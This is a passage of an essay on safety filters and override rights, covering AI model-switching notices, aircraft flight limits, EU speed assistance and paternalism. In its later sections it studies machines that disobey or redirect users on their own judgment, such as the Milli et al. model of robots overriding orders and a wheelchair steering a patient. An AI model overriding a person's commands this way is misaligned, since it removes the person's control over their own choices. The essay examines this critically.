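Anthropic's current fallback tells the user when a flagged request has switched the conversation to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a message that explains the switch and a label that names the model behind each such answer. The notice matters because the automated checks cover files, search results and stored memories as well as what the user typed, so the user may not know that something in an attached document caused the switch. The conversation also stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, so without a notice, one flagged request could lower the quality of every later answer.

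Users can also choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching to a weaker model. The safeguard still applies, but they can edit the message or decide whether they want the weaker model's answer.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction for some technical work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in early 2026, to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only an early test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, although developers could find the name of the answering model in their request logs. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead displays a message that extra safety checks are running and offers a faster, weaker model. The company promises that it "will not silently switch models through this control", but that promise doesn't cover every form of routing.

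### Developers' published rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the model should behave. Claude may decline all or part of a request without giving its reasons, but it must be open about declining and must not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. This is close to what the argument about notice requires, since the person knows to look elsewhere and the service doesn't have to explain its safeguards.

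The hidden limits on Fable 5 did what this rule forbids, but the constitution governs how Claude behaves, and the company added these limits by altering the prompt or the model's workings. A service can conceal things even when its model never does so on purpose, so a rule about openness needs to cover the routers, filters and prompt rewriters around a model as well as the model's own conduct.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says that it provides transparency mainly by publishing the document. It also commits to "further transparency" when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, for instance through hidden instructions or to comply with local laws. This is mostly advance notice about policies. A determined reader could learn from it that ChatGPT sometimes switches models, but it wouldn't alert someone when a switch happens during a conversation. OpenAI encourages but does not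 require developers who build on its models to follow the same principles, so a person using another company's app may not get even this notice.

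## The power to overrule or switch off the filter

When a light comes on as the car brakes, the driver knows that a filter has changed her command. If she thinks it was wrong to do so, knowing this helps her only if she can overrule the filter.

Measures of deviation leave out the power to overrule the filter. Suppose two cars make the same corrections for a year, but one has a button that cancels a correction. Its driver never presses it, so the cumulative deviation is the same in both cars. Many people would still say the driver with the button is more in charge, because each correction continues only as long as she allows it. On this view, autonomy depends on who has the final say as well as on how much the filter changes the driver's commands.

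### Domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known defence of a view like this. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if someone can interfere in her choices at will, even if they rarely or never do. He calls this domination. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave does as he likes only because the master lets him, and he has good reason to keep the master in a good mood.

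Pettit also thinks people can interfere without dominating. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only if you give 24 hours' notice. If you demand it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with you, but on terms you set and can change by tomorrow.

Suppose a car's manufacturer can change the car's filter over the internet. One night it makes the filter assume weaker brakes and adds a 5-metre buffer. The car now brakes 21 metres from a wall, a distance at which the filter did not intervene the day before. For Pettit, the driver was in a bad position even before the update, because the manufacturer could have sent it whenever it chose.

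Critics of Pettit, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is. A manufacturer that would lose customers by tightening the filter for no reason probably won't do it, so on their view the driver has lost very little freedom. Their view seems right about how much she should worry, but it makes her freedom depend on the manufacturer's commercial interests, which could change if, say, an insurer offered to pay for stricter settings.

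Fixed, published and contestable limits answer Pettit's objection to different degrees. Fixing the limits at the time of sale takes away the manufacturer's power to tighten them later, though it also prevents useful repairs. Publishing them lets the driver know what the manufacturer has decided, but it doesn't reduce the manufacturer's power over the driver. Contestability answers the objection best, because the manufacturer can no longer interfere at will if an independent body has to approve each new limit and drivers can get a bad one reversed. Similarly, Pettit thinks good laws interfere with people but don't dominate them if those people share control over the laws.

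So a driver can escape domination without an override, but she can't appeal against a correction while it is happening. If the filter brakes for a wall that isn't there, with a lorry close behind, a ruling in her favour six months later is no help. An override protects her in that moment, but if the manufacturer can delete it in the next update, she has it only with the manufacturer's permission. A driver needs both an override and a way to appeal if the filter can make dangerous mistakes and its maker can change it.

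### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airbus and Boeing both build fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers read the pilot's controls and move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The two companies differ on whether the pilot or the computer has the final say.

Airbus uses hard limits. Under its normal law, the set of rules the computers follow when everything is working, the pilot can't bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or raise the nose so far that the wings stall. With the flaps retracted, she also can't load the wings beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. The limits on bank and load are related. To stay level in a turn at a bank angle $\varphi$, the wings have to carry

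$$n=\frac{1}{\cos\varphi}$$

times the aircraft's weight. At 67 degrees this is about 2.6, so in a steeper turn the aircraft would need more lift than the load limit allows and would start to descend.

Boeing uses soft limits in the 777 and 787. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold the bank or increase it by turning the wheel harder. (Airbus's design resists at first too. If the pilot lets go of the stick beyond 33 degrees, the aircraft rolls back to 33.)

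A Boeing pilot can ask for more than the computers' limits allow, but an Airbus pilot can't do so with her stick. A deviation measure can miss this loss. When she pulls the stick all the way back, she is asking for the most the limits allow, and she gets it. The computers haven't changed her command, so the measured change is zero.

Hard limits also help pilots. If an alarm warns that the aircraft is about to hit a hillside, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back at once and leave the computers to find the steepest climb that won't stall the wings. A Boeing pilot has to find that point herself. But in a pull-up like this, regulators require an airliner's structure to survive 3.75 times the force of gravity, which is one and a half times its limit load. A pilot who will otherwise hit the hill might reasonably use some of the margin above the limit load and accept a bent wing, but Airbus's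 normal law doesn't let her.

Hard limits are most dangerous when the computers have false information. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. Because the two frozen sensors agreed, the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The computers then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The crew later switched off one of the units that process this data, which took the aircraft out of normal law and removed the protection. European regulators then ordered airlines to give crews a procedure for doing this. Pilots may therefore be able to disable even a hard limit if they know how.

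The makers' accident records can't show which design is better, because their aircraft differ in many other ways. The good reason for giving the pilot the final say is that she will sometimes have information the computers lack. Her autonomy shouldn't count for much, because she is flying someone else's aircraft and her passengers gain nothing from her freedom as such.

### Intelligent speed assistance

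Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares a car's speed with the legal limit, which it gets from cameras, digital maps or both. The EU made it compulsory for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), intelligent speed assistance (ISA) must not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts, and she must be able to switch it off. It comes back on whenever she starts the car.

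The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose an ISA system that warns the driver or one that controls the car's speed. A speed control system must start to act within 1.5 seconds of the car passing the limit. It cuts engine power, and in cars and vans it may also brake, but it may not slow the vehicle by more than 3 m/s². The speed must then settle at the limit or at most 5 km/h below it, so a manufacturer can't use ISA to impose a much lower limit of its own.

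The driver can override speed control with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator harder. In an ordinary car, the override lasts until she slows to the limit, takes her foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds or enters a road with a lower limit. Manufacturers may not make flooring the pedal the only way to override the system, but a driver who doesn't trust herself can choose a stiffer setting under which only flooring it works.

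These rules also partly answer Pettit's objection. Manufacturers have to offer new map data at least once a year and may send it over the air, but they don't control the law that determines what the car may do with that data and guarantees the override.

Most cars don't have speed control. According to The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?*, Intelligent Speed Assist (ISA) usually only warns the driver, so in those cars it is not a safety filter.

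The EU distinguishes between overriding a system and switching it off. Drivers must be able to override emergency braking and lane keeping too, but they can switch these systems off only one at a time, by a sequence of actions. ETSC, a European road-safety campaign group, wanted the same for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). The distinction is sensible because switching a system off removes every later correction on that journey, whereas an override affects only one. People also have less reason to switch off a system that is easy to override.

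Many drivers switch ISA off anyway. GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'* reports that, in a survey of more than 1,500 drivers by the consumer group Which?, nearly half of those with speed assistance turned it off at least some of the time because they felt they didn't need it. Restarting ISA on every journey makes such a driver repeat a decision she may have thought about carefully. That is reasonable when speeding endangers other people, but it would be harder to defend for a system that protected only her.

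Others have a better reason to distrust it, because it can get the speed limit wrong. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reports tests by Thatcham Research in which three cars showed the right limit after only 74.3% to 90.3% of changes. *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that some systems displayed limits that don't exist in British law. A system can pass the EU's own road test while getting the limit wrong for up to 10% of the distance. If the driver couldn't override the limit, a misread sign could keep a car at 30 miles per hour on a motorway.

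### Physical and rational control

In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) distinguish physical control over a machine from rational control. Physical control is the ability to stop the machine or intervene effectively, which takes time, knowledge, skill and controls within reach. Rational control is broader, and people have it if the machine doesn't manipulate or deceive them, if it responds to the features of the world that they think matter, and if they have given informed consent to its use. For someone deciding whether to overrule a filter, rational control means understanding what the filter is doing and why well enough to judge whether it is right.

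A person can have physical control without rational control. The Lufthansa crew could reach the switches from the start, but the switches helped only once someone had connected them with the fault. The Lion Air pilots were worse off, because they had never heard of MCAS. ISA makes the judgment much easier, because the dashboard must show the limit the system has found whenever the car is over it. A driver who sees "30" on the dashboard and "70" on a sign knows what has gone wrong. A driver whose filter relies on a neural network with 133 inputs cannot make such a comparison.

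Suppose a filter brakes in fog because its radar has detected a stationary car. The driver sees an empty road, concludes that the radar is faulty and presses the override. She has full physical control, but like the pedestrian who steps out without noticing a car, she has not decided to risk a crash. Stopping her would be soft paternalism, and it would also protect anyone in the other car.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that machines which refuse commands should give their reasons, partly so that people can judge whether to insist. They would let a user overrule a refusal that protects only the user. But they say a blind woman should have no power to overrule her robot guide dog when it refuses to cross a road because a driver is running a red light, although the danger is mainly to her. The likeliest reason for this exception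 is that she doesn't know about the car. If so, her ignorance justifies the refusal, and the first thing the dog should do is tell her.

Sometimes a filter has to act before anyone can assess its reasons. A car rolling at 10 metres per second, for example, reaches a wall 18 metres away in 1.8 seconds. A stunt driver who means to hit a foam wall therefore has to say so before she sets off. Porter and colleagues suggest that when a passenger is not already driving, as in a driverless taxi, the vehicle may do better to stop safely before handing over control. Otherwise the passenger could be blamed for a crash she had little chance of preventing.

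### When other people bear the risk

The most serious objection to an override is that people will use it when the filter is most needed. Essential Evidence 4 Scotland's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024) gives estimates, based on field trials, of how much ISA would reduce serious road injuries if every vehicle had it:

| Type of ISA | Estimated reduction in serious injuries |
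|---|---|
| Intervenes, no override | Up to 29% |
| Intervenes, driver can override | 12% |
| Warns only | 3% |

On these figures, allowing an override loses more than half of the benefit. The figures are projections, and others are more optimistic. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance set for launch on all new EU vehicle types* claims that systems that cut engine power but allow an override could reduce road deaths by 20%.

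Drivers who most need ISA tend to use it least. In *Would those who need ISA use it?*, drivers with a voluntary system had it on for about half their driving time, and those who admitted to enjoying speeding were less likely to use it. In British field trials between 2004 and 2006, drivers also tended to override the system on the roads where they perhaps needed it most.

Results are more encouraging in New York City, which fitted about 500 of its own vehicles with ISA that holds back the engine. ETSC's *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024) reports that these vehicles spent 64% less time more than 11 miles per hour over the limit than a control group, although the city's press release describes a comparison with earlier testing. Vehicles with a history of speeding also improved by 49%, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026).

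These drivers could override the system, but only by pressing a button that suspended it for 15 seconds. Government Fleet reports about 600 presses during the early pilot, most of them in the first weeks, when drivers were trying it out. In total, ISA was suspended for at most two and a half hours. The drivers were city employees in vehicles that their employer monitored, so private motorists might press the button far more often. Still, the trial is good evidence that a filter can work with an override if using the override takes a deliberate act and its effect soon ends.

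Pettit's argument doesn't favour the driver once other people are at risk. If she can cancel a speed limiter whenever she likes, the pedestrians on her street depend on her goodwill for part of their safety. The law gives them some protection, but a fine comes only after she has sped. Her claim to direct her own conduct doesn't include a claim to decide how much danger they face, so the case for an override has to rest on the filter's mistakes. That case is strong when the system misreads one speed limit in four and weakens as the system improves.

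Whether drivers should be able to override ISA also depends on the route. A London bus follows the same streets every day, so its speed limits are fairly easy to map correctly. Carsten (2018) describes a trial on two London bus routes in which drivers could override ISA only in an emergency. There is also a case for taking drivers' records into account. Jervis, in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars*, reports a call to fit limiters to repeat offenders' cars. A court could then hear a driver's objections before taking away her override, whereas a manufacturer's update would remove it without a hearing.

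### Making an override harder to use

Between a hard limit and a free choice, a designer can make overruling the filter possible but not effortless.

| Design | What it helps to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra effort, such as a harder push on the pedal | Overruling by accident or inattention | A panicking person may push hard by mistake |
| Delay before the override takes effect | Overruling on impulse | Too slow for emergencies |
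| A stated reason | Overruling without thinking or without a record | Takes time, and people can lie |
| Override only for risks to oneself | Imposing danger on others | Many risks are shared |

Extra effort works well for ISA, since a driver who has drifted over the limit won't press harder unless she means to. It is a poor choice for emergency braking at low speed, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press it as hard as she can when the car fails to slow, and the filter would register this as a deliberate override. A separate button would be safer there.

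A delay helps against temptation, as with the drinks cupboard, but near the wall a two-second delay has the same effect as a refusal. Delays suit changes to settings better than overrides of single corrections. For example, a wheelchair user could ask for a faster indoor speed and get it the next morning.

Slavkovik and colleagues would require users who override a refusal to show that they are authorized and to accept liability for the result. This would suit an operator who wants to risk damaging a robot, since she or her employer can pay for the damage. Liability protects a pedestrian much less, because compensation can't undo a death. The scheme also lets users overrule a refusal to break the law but not a refusal to endanger their surroundings, which leaves a gap for commands that do both, such as speeding past a school. The stricter rule should apply in such cases, since many traffic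 laws exist to protect other people.

The last design fits the argument from respect best, because it gives each person the final say over risks to herself alone. It works like the racing-filter setting that lets a driver slide onto the grass but not hit another car, except that she turns it on by overriding the filter. The override would seldom be available on ordinary roads, because the filter would have to keep preventing every failure whenever it couldn't determine whether anyone else was at risk.

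Any override is also riskier with a least-change filter than with a last-resort one. Suppose the driver of the car that starts 18 metres from the wall cancels the filter after one second of correction and rolls on. With the least-change filter, she is 8.41 metres from the wall at 9.17 metres per second, and she hits it in under a second. With the last-resort filter, she is 10.5 metres away at 5 metres per second, and after another second of rolling she still has 3 metres more than she needs to stop. The least-change filter leaves her no spare distance in which to overrule it, realise she was wrong and still stop in time. A designer who wants a usable override therefore has to make the filter correct people earlier or correct them more.

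## When a larger or earlier change would serve the person better

An override protects a person from a filter that intervenes when it shouldn't. A least-change filter can also serve a person badly by doing nothing, because it lets every safe command through, including one that defeats her own purpose.

Suppose a woman in a powered wheelchair has a 10:00 appointment at a hospital's eye clinic, which turns away anyone who arrives late. At 9:50 she comes to a junction. The eye clinic is 240 metres to the left, but she turns right, towards the ear clinic, which is also 240 metres away. The corridor is wide and empty, and she drives at a steady 1 metre per second. Her chair never comes near the edge of the safe set, so the filter passes all her commands. She reaches the ear clinic at 9:54, discovers her mistake, turns round and gets to the eye clinic at 10:02.

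She would have been on time if she had turned back within three minutes of the junction. Software with access to her calendar could have used those minutes in several ways. The table assumes that any message reaches her after 20 seconds and that she acts on it at once. Without a message, she notices nothing until she gets to the ear clinic.

| Response | Arrival if she wants the eye clinic | Effect if she really wants the ear clinic |
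|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10:02 | None |
| Tell her the eye clinic is the other way | 9:55 | A needless message |
| Ask her where she is going | 9:55 | A needless question |
| Slow the chair to half speed | 10:06 | A four-minute delay |
| Redirect the chair to the left | 9:54 | She ends up at the wrong clinic |

Telling her or asking her leaves her command unchanged, so a designer can add either to a least-change filter without breaking the rule. Asking also lets her correct the software, for instance if the appointment has moved. Slowing her down is a smaller change than redirecting her by most deviation measures, but it makes her later than doing nothing would. It gives her an extra minute to turn back, but no reason to do so.

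What the chair should do depends on why she turned right, but the filter receives the same joystick movement whatever her reason. She may have misread a sign, in which case her command doesn't match her aim. Or she may know the way and want to collect hearing-aid batteries from the ear clinic first, accepting that she may be late. The six-week wait for another appointment would be a real harm, but few designers would include it with collisions in the failure set. Or she may be heading for the exit beyond the ear clinic because she dreads the injection due in her eye. She wants to leave now, but she could lose some of her sight if she misses the treatment.

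### When a robot does better by disobeying

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the objection a mathematical form. In their model, a person and a robot go through many rounds together. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both want whatever is best for the person, which the model scores as a reward:

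$$R(s,a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of numbers that describe action $a$ in situation $s$, such as how long a route takes and how bumpy it is. The list $\theta$ contains a weight for each feature, which measures how much the person cares about it. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot has to infer it from her orders. The rounds are independent, so the robot's action in one doesn't affect the next.

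Let $o_n$ be the order in round $n$ and $a_n$ the action that the robot takes. The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows the order. Its advantage is the extra reward it can expect to achieve compared with following the order:

$$\mathcal{O}_n=P(a_n=o_n),\qquad \Delta_n=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n,a_n)-R(s_n,o_n)\big]$$

Milli and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "autonomy advantage", meaning the robot's autonomy, not the person's. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

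A perfectly rational person always orders the action that is best for her, while a "noisily rational" person makes mistakes but is more likely to order an action the better it is for her. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot is never expected to do worse than an obedient robot in any round, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it does better than an obedient robot in at least some rounds, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best for the person. Its advantage is eventually largest with people who choose badly, although it learns what they want more slowly because their orders are poorer evidence of it.

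The proof relies on the reward being a weighted sum, which lets the robot calculate each action's expected reward from its average estimate of $\theta$, given the person's orders so far. The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The person's order is one of the available actions, so this choice can't be worse on average than obeying. If she is perfectly rational, her order is the best action under every $\theta$ that remains possible, so the robot obeys. If she isn't, the robot's estimate gets closer to the true $\theta$ over many rounds, provided it gave the true $\theta$ some probability at the start, and it eventually receives orders that it can improve on.

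A simplified version of the wheelchair case shows how this works. Give the chair a reward of 1 for heading towards the clinic she wants and 0 otherwise. Suppose that she turns the right way nine times out of ten, and that her calendar makes the software 95% sure, before she steers, that she wants the eye clinic. Once she has turned towards the ear clinic, the probability that she wants the eye clinic is

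$$\frac{0.95\times 0.1}{0.95\times 0.1+0.05\times 0.9}\approx 0.68$$

Redirecting her then has an expected reward of 0.68, compared with 0.32 for obeying. In this example, redirecting is better only if the probability the software assigned to her aim before she steered is higher than the probability that she steers correctly.

This is a good argument against the idea that obedience always serves people best, but it supports redirecting her less than it seems to. The robot in the model can't send a message, so the theorem compares redirecting her with obeying her and never with telling her. Telling her would have got her to the clinic on time without taking the joystick from her. The reward also leaves out any wish to steer for herself. It depends only on the situation and the action, so an action gets the same reward whether she ordered it or the robot imposed it. If overruling her does more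 than 0.36 of harm on the same scale, whether or not the software is right, the chair should let her go on.

### What the model leaves out

Milli and colleagues also warn about software that leaves out something a person cares about. Suppose three routes to the garden take four, six and eight minutes, and the woman chooses the six-minute one because it passes an aquarium. If the software's only feature is travel time, no weight on that feature makes her route the single best choice. Someone who values speed would take the four-minute route, and someone who likes long journeys would take the eight-minute one. The software therefore treats her order as a mistake and takes her another way, however often she asks for the aquarium route.

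In simulations where ten features mattered to the person, robots whose models left out some of those features disobeyed too much and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed too much, because more features give more ways to explain an order as sensible, but they still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

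A wrong estimate of her reliability can also lead the chair to overrule her. If the woman actually takes only one wrong turning in 50, the probability that she wants the eye clinic drops from 68% to 28%, and redirecting her is a mistake. Milli and colleagues show that a simpler robot avoids this problem by using the $\theta$ that makes her orders most likely and ignoring its earlier beliefs about $\theta$. Changing her assumed reliability makes this estimate larger or smaller but doesn't change which action the robot rates best. If any robot that infers $\theta$ and acts on it would follow a person's first order, the simpler robot would too. In the wheelchair, it would ignore the calendar and turn as she ordered.

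This tendency provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in the simulation, and calculates whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. With the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, the features probably leave out something the person cares about, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test can fail to detect a missing feature, though. If the aquarium were on the eight-minute route, the software could attribute every visit to a liking for long journeys.

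Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience until then. Later work develops related ideas without testing their theorem. He and colleagues simulated a robot arm that redirects people by moving towards their most probable goal, with a controller designed to withstand their pushes. If a person's real goal were missing from the software's list, the controller would resist the pushes that showed the mistake. Slavkovik and colleagues allow for an exchange of reasons, which the 2017 model lacks. They also suggest that a machine could check commands at random at first and learn which people, tasks and settings call for closer checking. The machine might then ask the woman more questions in a hospital she doesn't know than at home.

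### Mistaken commands

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill considers a case much like the wrong turning, in which a person is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, anyone may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible rather than certain, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should only warn him. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

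The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not voluntary enough, such as those based on a factual mistake. Hard paternalism also interferes with the informed and voluntary choices of competent adults. Dworkin applies the distinction to the bridge, supposing that the man speaks only Japanese and nobody there can warn him of the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist has to let him, while a hard paternalist might not.

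Soft paternalism clearly covers the woman who misread the sign. It permits the chair to intervene before she comes to any harm, when a least-change filter would not. But it permits only as much interference as she needs to make an informed choice, and a message 20 seconds after the junction is enough for that. If she is deep in a phone call and doesn't react, the chair could stop for a few seconds and repeat the message. She can then turn round herself. Her mistake therefore supports an earlier intervention much more than a larger one.

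Forcible intervention is justified only when there is no time to send the person a message. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman. A man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in talking to a friend on a subway platform that he steps onto a downtown train, and the friend drags him off. London and Heidari say that paternalism towards a competent adult is justified if the person interfering knows what the other would choose on reflection, the other doesn't know some fact that would change his choice, there is no way to tell him in time, and the interference is no worse for him than what it prevents. Stopping the whole train or injuring the man would not meet the last condition.

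The corridor example fails the condition about time, because the woman has three minutes. Suppose instead that she is about to roll onto a shuttle bus to another hospital and its doors are closing. The chair could hold her at the kerb for five seconds and tell her where the bus is going. If the software is right about her aim, this brief stop would meet all four conditions. Driving her to the eye clinic would not, since she can take herself there once she knows.

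Some people can't use the information, however early it comes. If the woman has severe dementia, a message may not help her choose. London and Heidari describe the standard that many courts apply when someone else must decide for such a person, which is to choose as she would have chosen by her own values. By that standard, a carer could have the chair redirect her, but that wouldn't mean chairs should redirect everyone.

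### Harms that are real but small

The woman who wants her batteries first understands her situation, including the risk of being late and the six-week wait for a new appointment. Mill would let the chair do no more than warn her, and a warning would add little because she already knows the risk.

In Feinberg's theory, the case for interfering with her is even weaker. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a choice must be more voluntary to deserve protection when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. Someone who risks a six-week wait need not have thought as carefully as someone about to drink poison. So the modest size and chance of repair that keep a harm out of the failure set also lower the standard her choice has to meet.

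She may still be wrong about part of it, such as expecting to get the batteries in a minute when there is a queue of 15 people. Dworkin defines weak paternalism as interfering with the means people choose when those means will defeat their own ends, and strong paternalism as interfering because their ends are mistaken. In his example, a weak paternalist may stop a man from jumping out of a window if the man thinks he will float to the ground, but not if he jumps because he values spontaneity. Telling the woman about the queue corrects her view of the means, while keeping her from the queue because eyes matter more than batteries would be strong paternalism.

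A designer could avoid this argument by adding lateness to the failure set, which is mathematically easy. The last point from which she can reach the eye clinic by 10:00 is 180 metres past the junction, and a filter could turn the chair round there, just as another filter brakes before a wall. But each calendar entry would then take priority over anything else she wanted to do. Missing the appointment does some harm to the clinic and its other patients. Under Mill's principle, a hospital may hold her accountable for that harm, perhaps with a fee, but the harm is a poor reason for her own chair to turn her round.

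### Choices that a later self may regret

The woman who dreads her injection learns nothing new from a message, because she knows where the clinic is and what may happen to her eyes. If she has thought it through and her fear hasn't overwhelmed her judgment, soft paternalism gives no reason to interfere, even if she will regret her choice later. Arneson illustrates Feinberg's view with young people who choose to smoke although they know that older smokers tend to wish they had never started. If their choice is voluntary enough now, stopping them for the sake of their older selves is hard paternalism.

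Feinberg, in *Legal Paternalism*, discusses what the state may force people to do for their own good, and milder measures may be easier to defend. According to Arneson, Feinberg accepts that a government may tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Slowing the chair whenever the woman heads for the exit would discourage her in a similar way, by taking her time rather than her money. But Mill thought that taxing alcohol purely to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it. His view seems the better guide for the chair, because a shopper can avoid a cigarette tax by buying something else, while the woman has no other way to move about.

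Arneson rejects Feinberg's position, arguing that an absolute ban on hard paternalism is fanatical because a person may have an enormous amount to lose and the interference may be very slight. This is persuasive in principle, and her sight is a great deal to lose. But a slight interference, such as a ten-second stop at the exit, won't change her mind if she has already decided. Carrying her to the clinic against her will is not slight, and it wouldn't save her sight, since she could still refuse the injection there.

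London and Heidari approach the question through capabilities, as Byskov does. They hold that nobody may push a person below a basic minimum of these, such as health and control over her surroundings. They also require any interference to respect her own plans:

$$\forall\, b\in M(Q,v)\ \ \exists\, b'\in Q' :\ v(b')\succeq v(b)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of lives open to her before the interference, $Q'$ is the set open to her afterwards, and $v$ rates each life on each of her considered goals. The set $M(Q,v)$ contains her best lives in $Q$, those for which no other life in $Q$ is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The condition requires that for each of these lives, $Q'$ contains one that is at least as good on every goal.

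If, on reflection, she values living without repeated injections, a life without treatment may be one of her best, even though her sight would be worse. Taking her to the clinic by force would remove that possibility. If her dread is only a passing feeling that she would set aside on a calmer day, the untreated life is not among her best, and the condition doesn't protect it. The account draws the right distinction, but the joystick movement is the same in both cases, so the chair can't use it to tell them apart. Even if her dread is passing, she isn't ignorant of any fact, so taking her by force would still fail the test for justified paternalism.

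*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same problem for software assistants. A person's wishes may conflict with her long-term health, and an assistant meant to serve her interests then needs a way to decide which comes first. The authors expect most guidance to come from users and from principles that society adopts for each use.

Protecting a person's skills is harder still, because it may call for less help. The authors count long-term loss of mental skills as a harm to users, even if no one else benefits from it. If the woman asks her chair to drive itself everywhere, she may come to rely on it, as the racing and maze studies weakly suggest, and stop learning her way around. A designer could make the chair refuse some of these requests. Dworkin describes a possible justification, that restricting someone's autonomy now can sometimes protect it in the long run, as when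 the state keeps people from drugs that destroy the mind. But she can usually recover a lost sense of direction with practice, so this argument supports offering her practice rather than forcing it on her.

### Authorizing interference in advance

People who foresee their own lapses can arrange for someone to override them later. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract. On an ordinary day, the woman could instruct her chair to take her to the eye clinic whenever an injection is due, even if she steers for the exit. By Dworkin's definition, interference is paternalistic only without the person's consent, which she has given. Feinberg's theory also allows the override, because a past voluntary choice can rightfully limit a present one.

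London and Heidari give similar examples. Someone could install software before a night out that stops her sending messages if she can't solve simple maths problems. An older person who worries about fraud could have an AI system disconnect suspicious calls or block purchases of gift cards. They find such systems acceptable because the user starts them herself to guard against behaviour she can foresee, and the restriction is limited in time and extent. The justification depends on her instruction, because a drunk person who wants to write to an old boyfriend may know all the relevant facts.

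Advance authorization can therefore justify redirecting in all three versions of the wheelchair case, and it is the only ground considered here that clearly covers the third. It covers the batteries only if she has said the appointment comes before other errands. It also fits the least-change rule's respect for commands, since the chair would be following one of her commands over another.

Mill describes the outer limit of a Ulysses contract. He says that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would give up all his future liberty in a single act. An instruction for one clinic on certain mornings is far from that limit, but "always take me where my doctor wants" is closer to it.

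Telling a lapse from a change of mind is harder. Odysseus knew in advance that the song would make him beg for release. The woman may steer for the exit because she is afraid, or because she has a fever and the nurse has told her to come back next week. If the chair ignores everything she does that morning, it may take her to a closed clinic. If it obeys any cancellation, the instruction won't stop her from leaving out of fear. She could name a friend to hear her reasons by telephone and decide whether to release her.

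### What a defender of the rule can reply

The defender's easiest reply is that advice gives the person everything she needs without taking control. That is fully true for the wrong turning in the corridor, but not at the shuttle bus, where the doors close before she can take in a message, or for anyone who can't understand or use the advice. Advice also doesn't help the woman who is afraid, because she doesn't lack information, although the defender can say this shows only that her choice is her own.

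Even advice that leaves a person's command unchanged can serve someone else's purpose. Mill thought people must be free to advise each other on whatever they are free to do, but he was less sure about advisers who profit from what they recommend. For example, a shop in the hospital might pay the chair's maker to suggest that she visit on the way.

Another reply is that machines misread people's aims. London and Heidari expect such mistakes to be common enough that designers should keep paternalism to a minimum. For example, suppose the woman makes 100 turns a day and one of them is wrong. If the software detects 90% of wrong turns but also flags 5% of correct ones, it will intervene about six times a day, and about five of those interventions will be errors. Five needless messages a day would be a nuisance, but five needless redirections would make the chair nearly useless.

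This is a strong argument against redirecting people based on a guess, but it fails when the software doesn't need to guess. If she typed "eye clinic" into the chair that morning, a right turn conflicts with her stated destination, and the software needs very little inference to ask her about it. The argument also weakens as the software improves. A defender who relies only on the risk of error has to accept redirection once the error rate is low enough, and many defenders would not want to.

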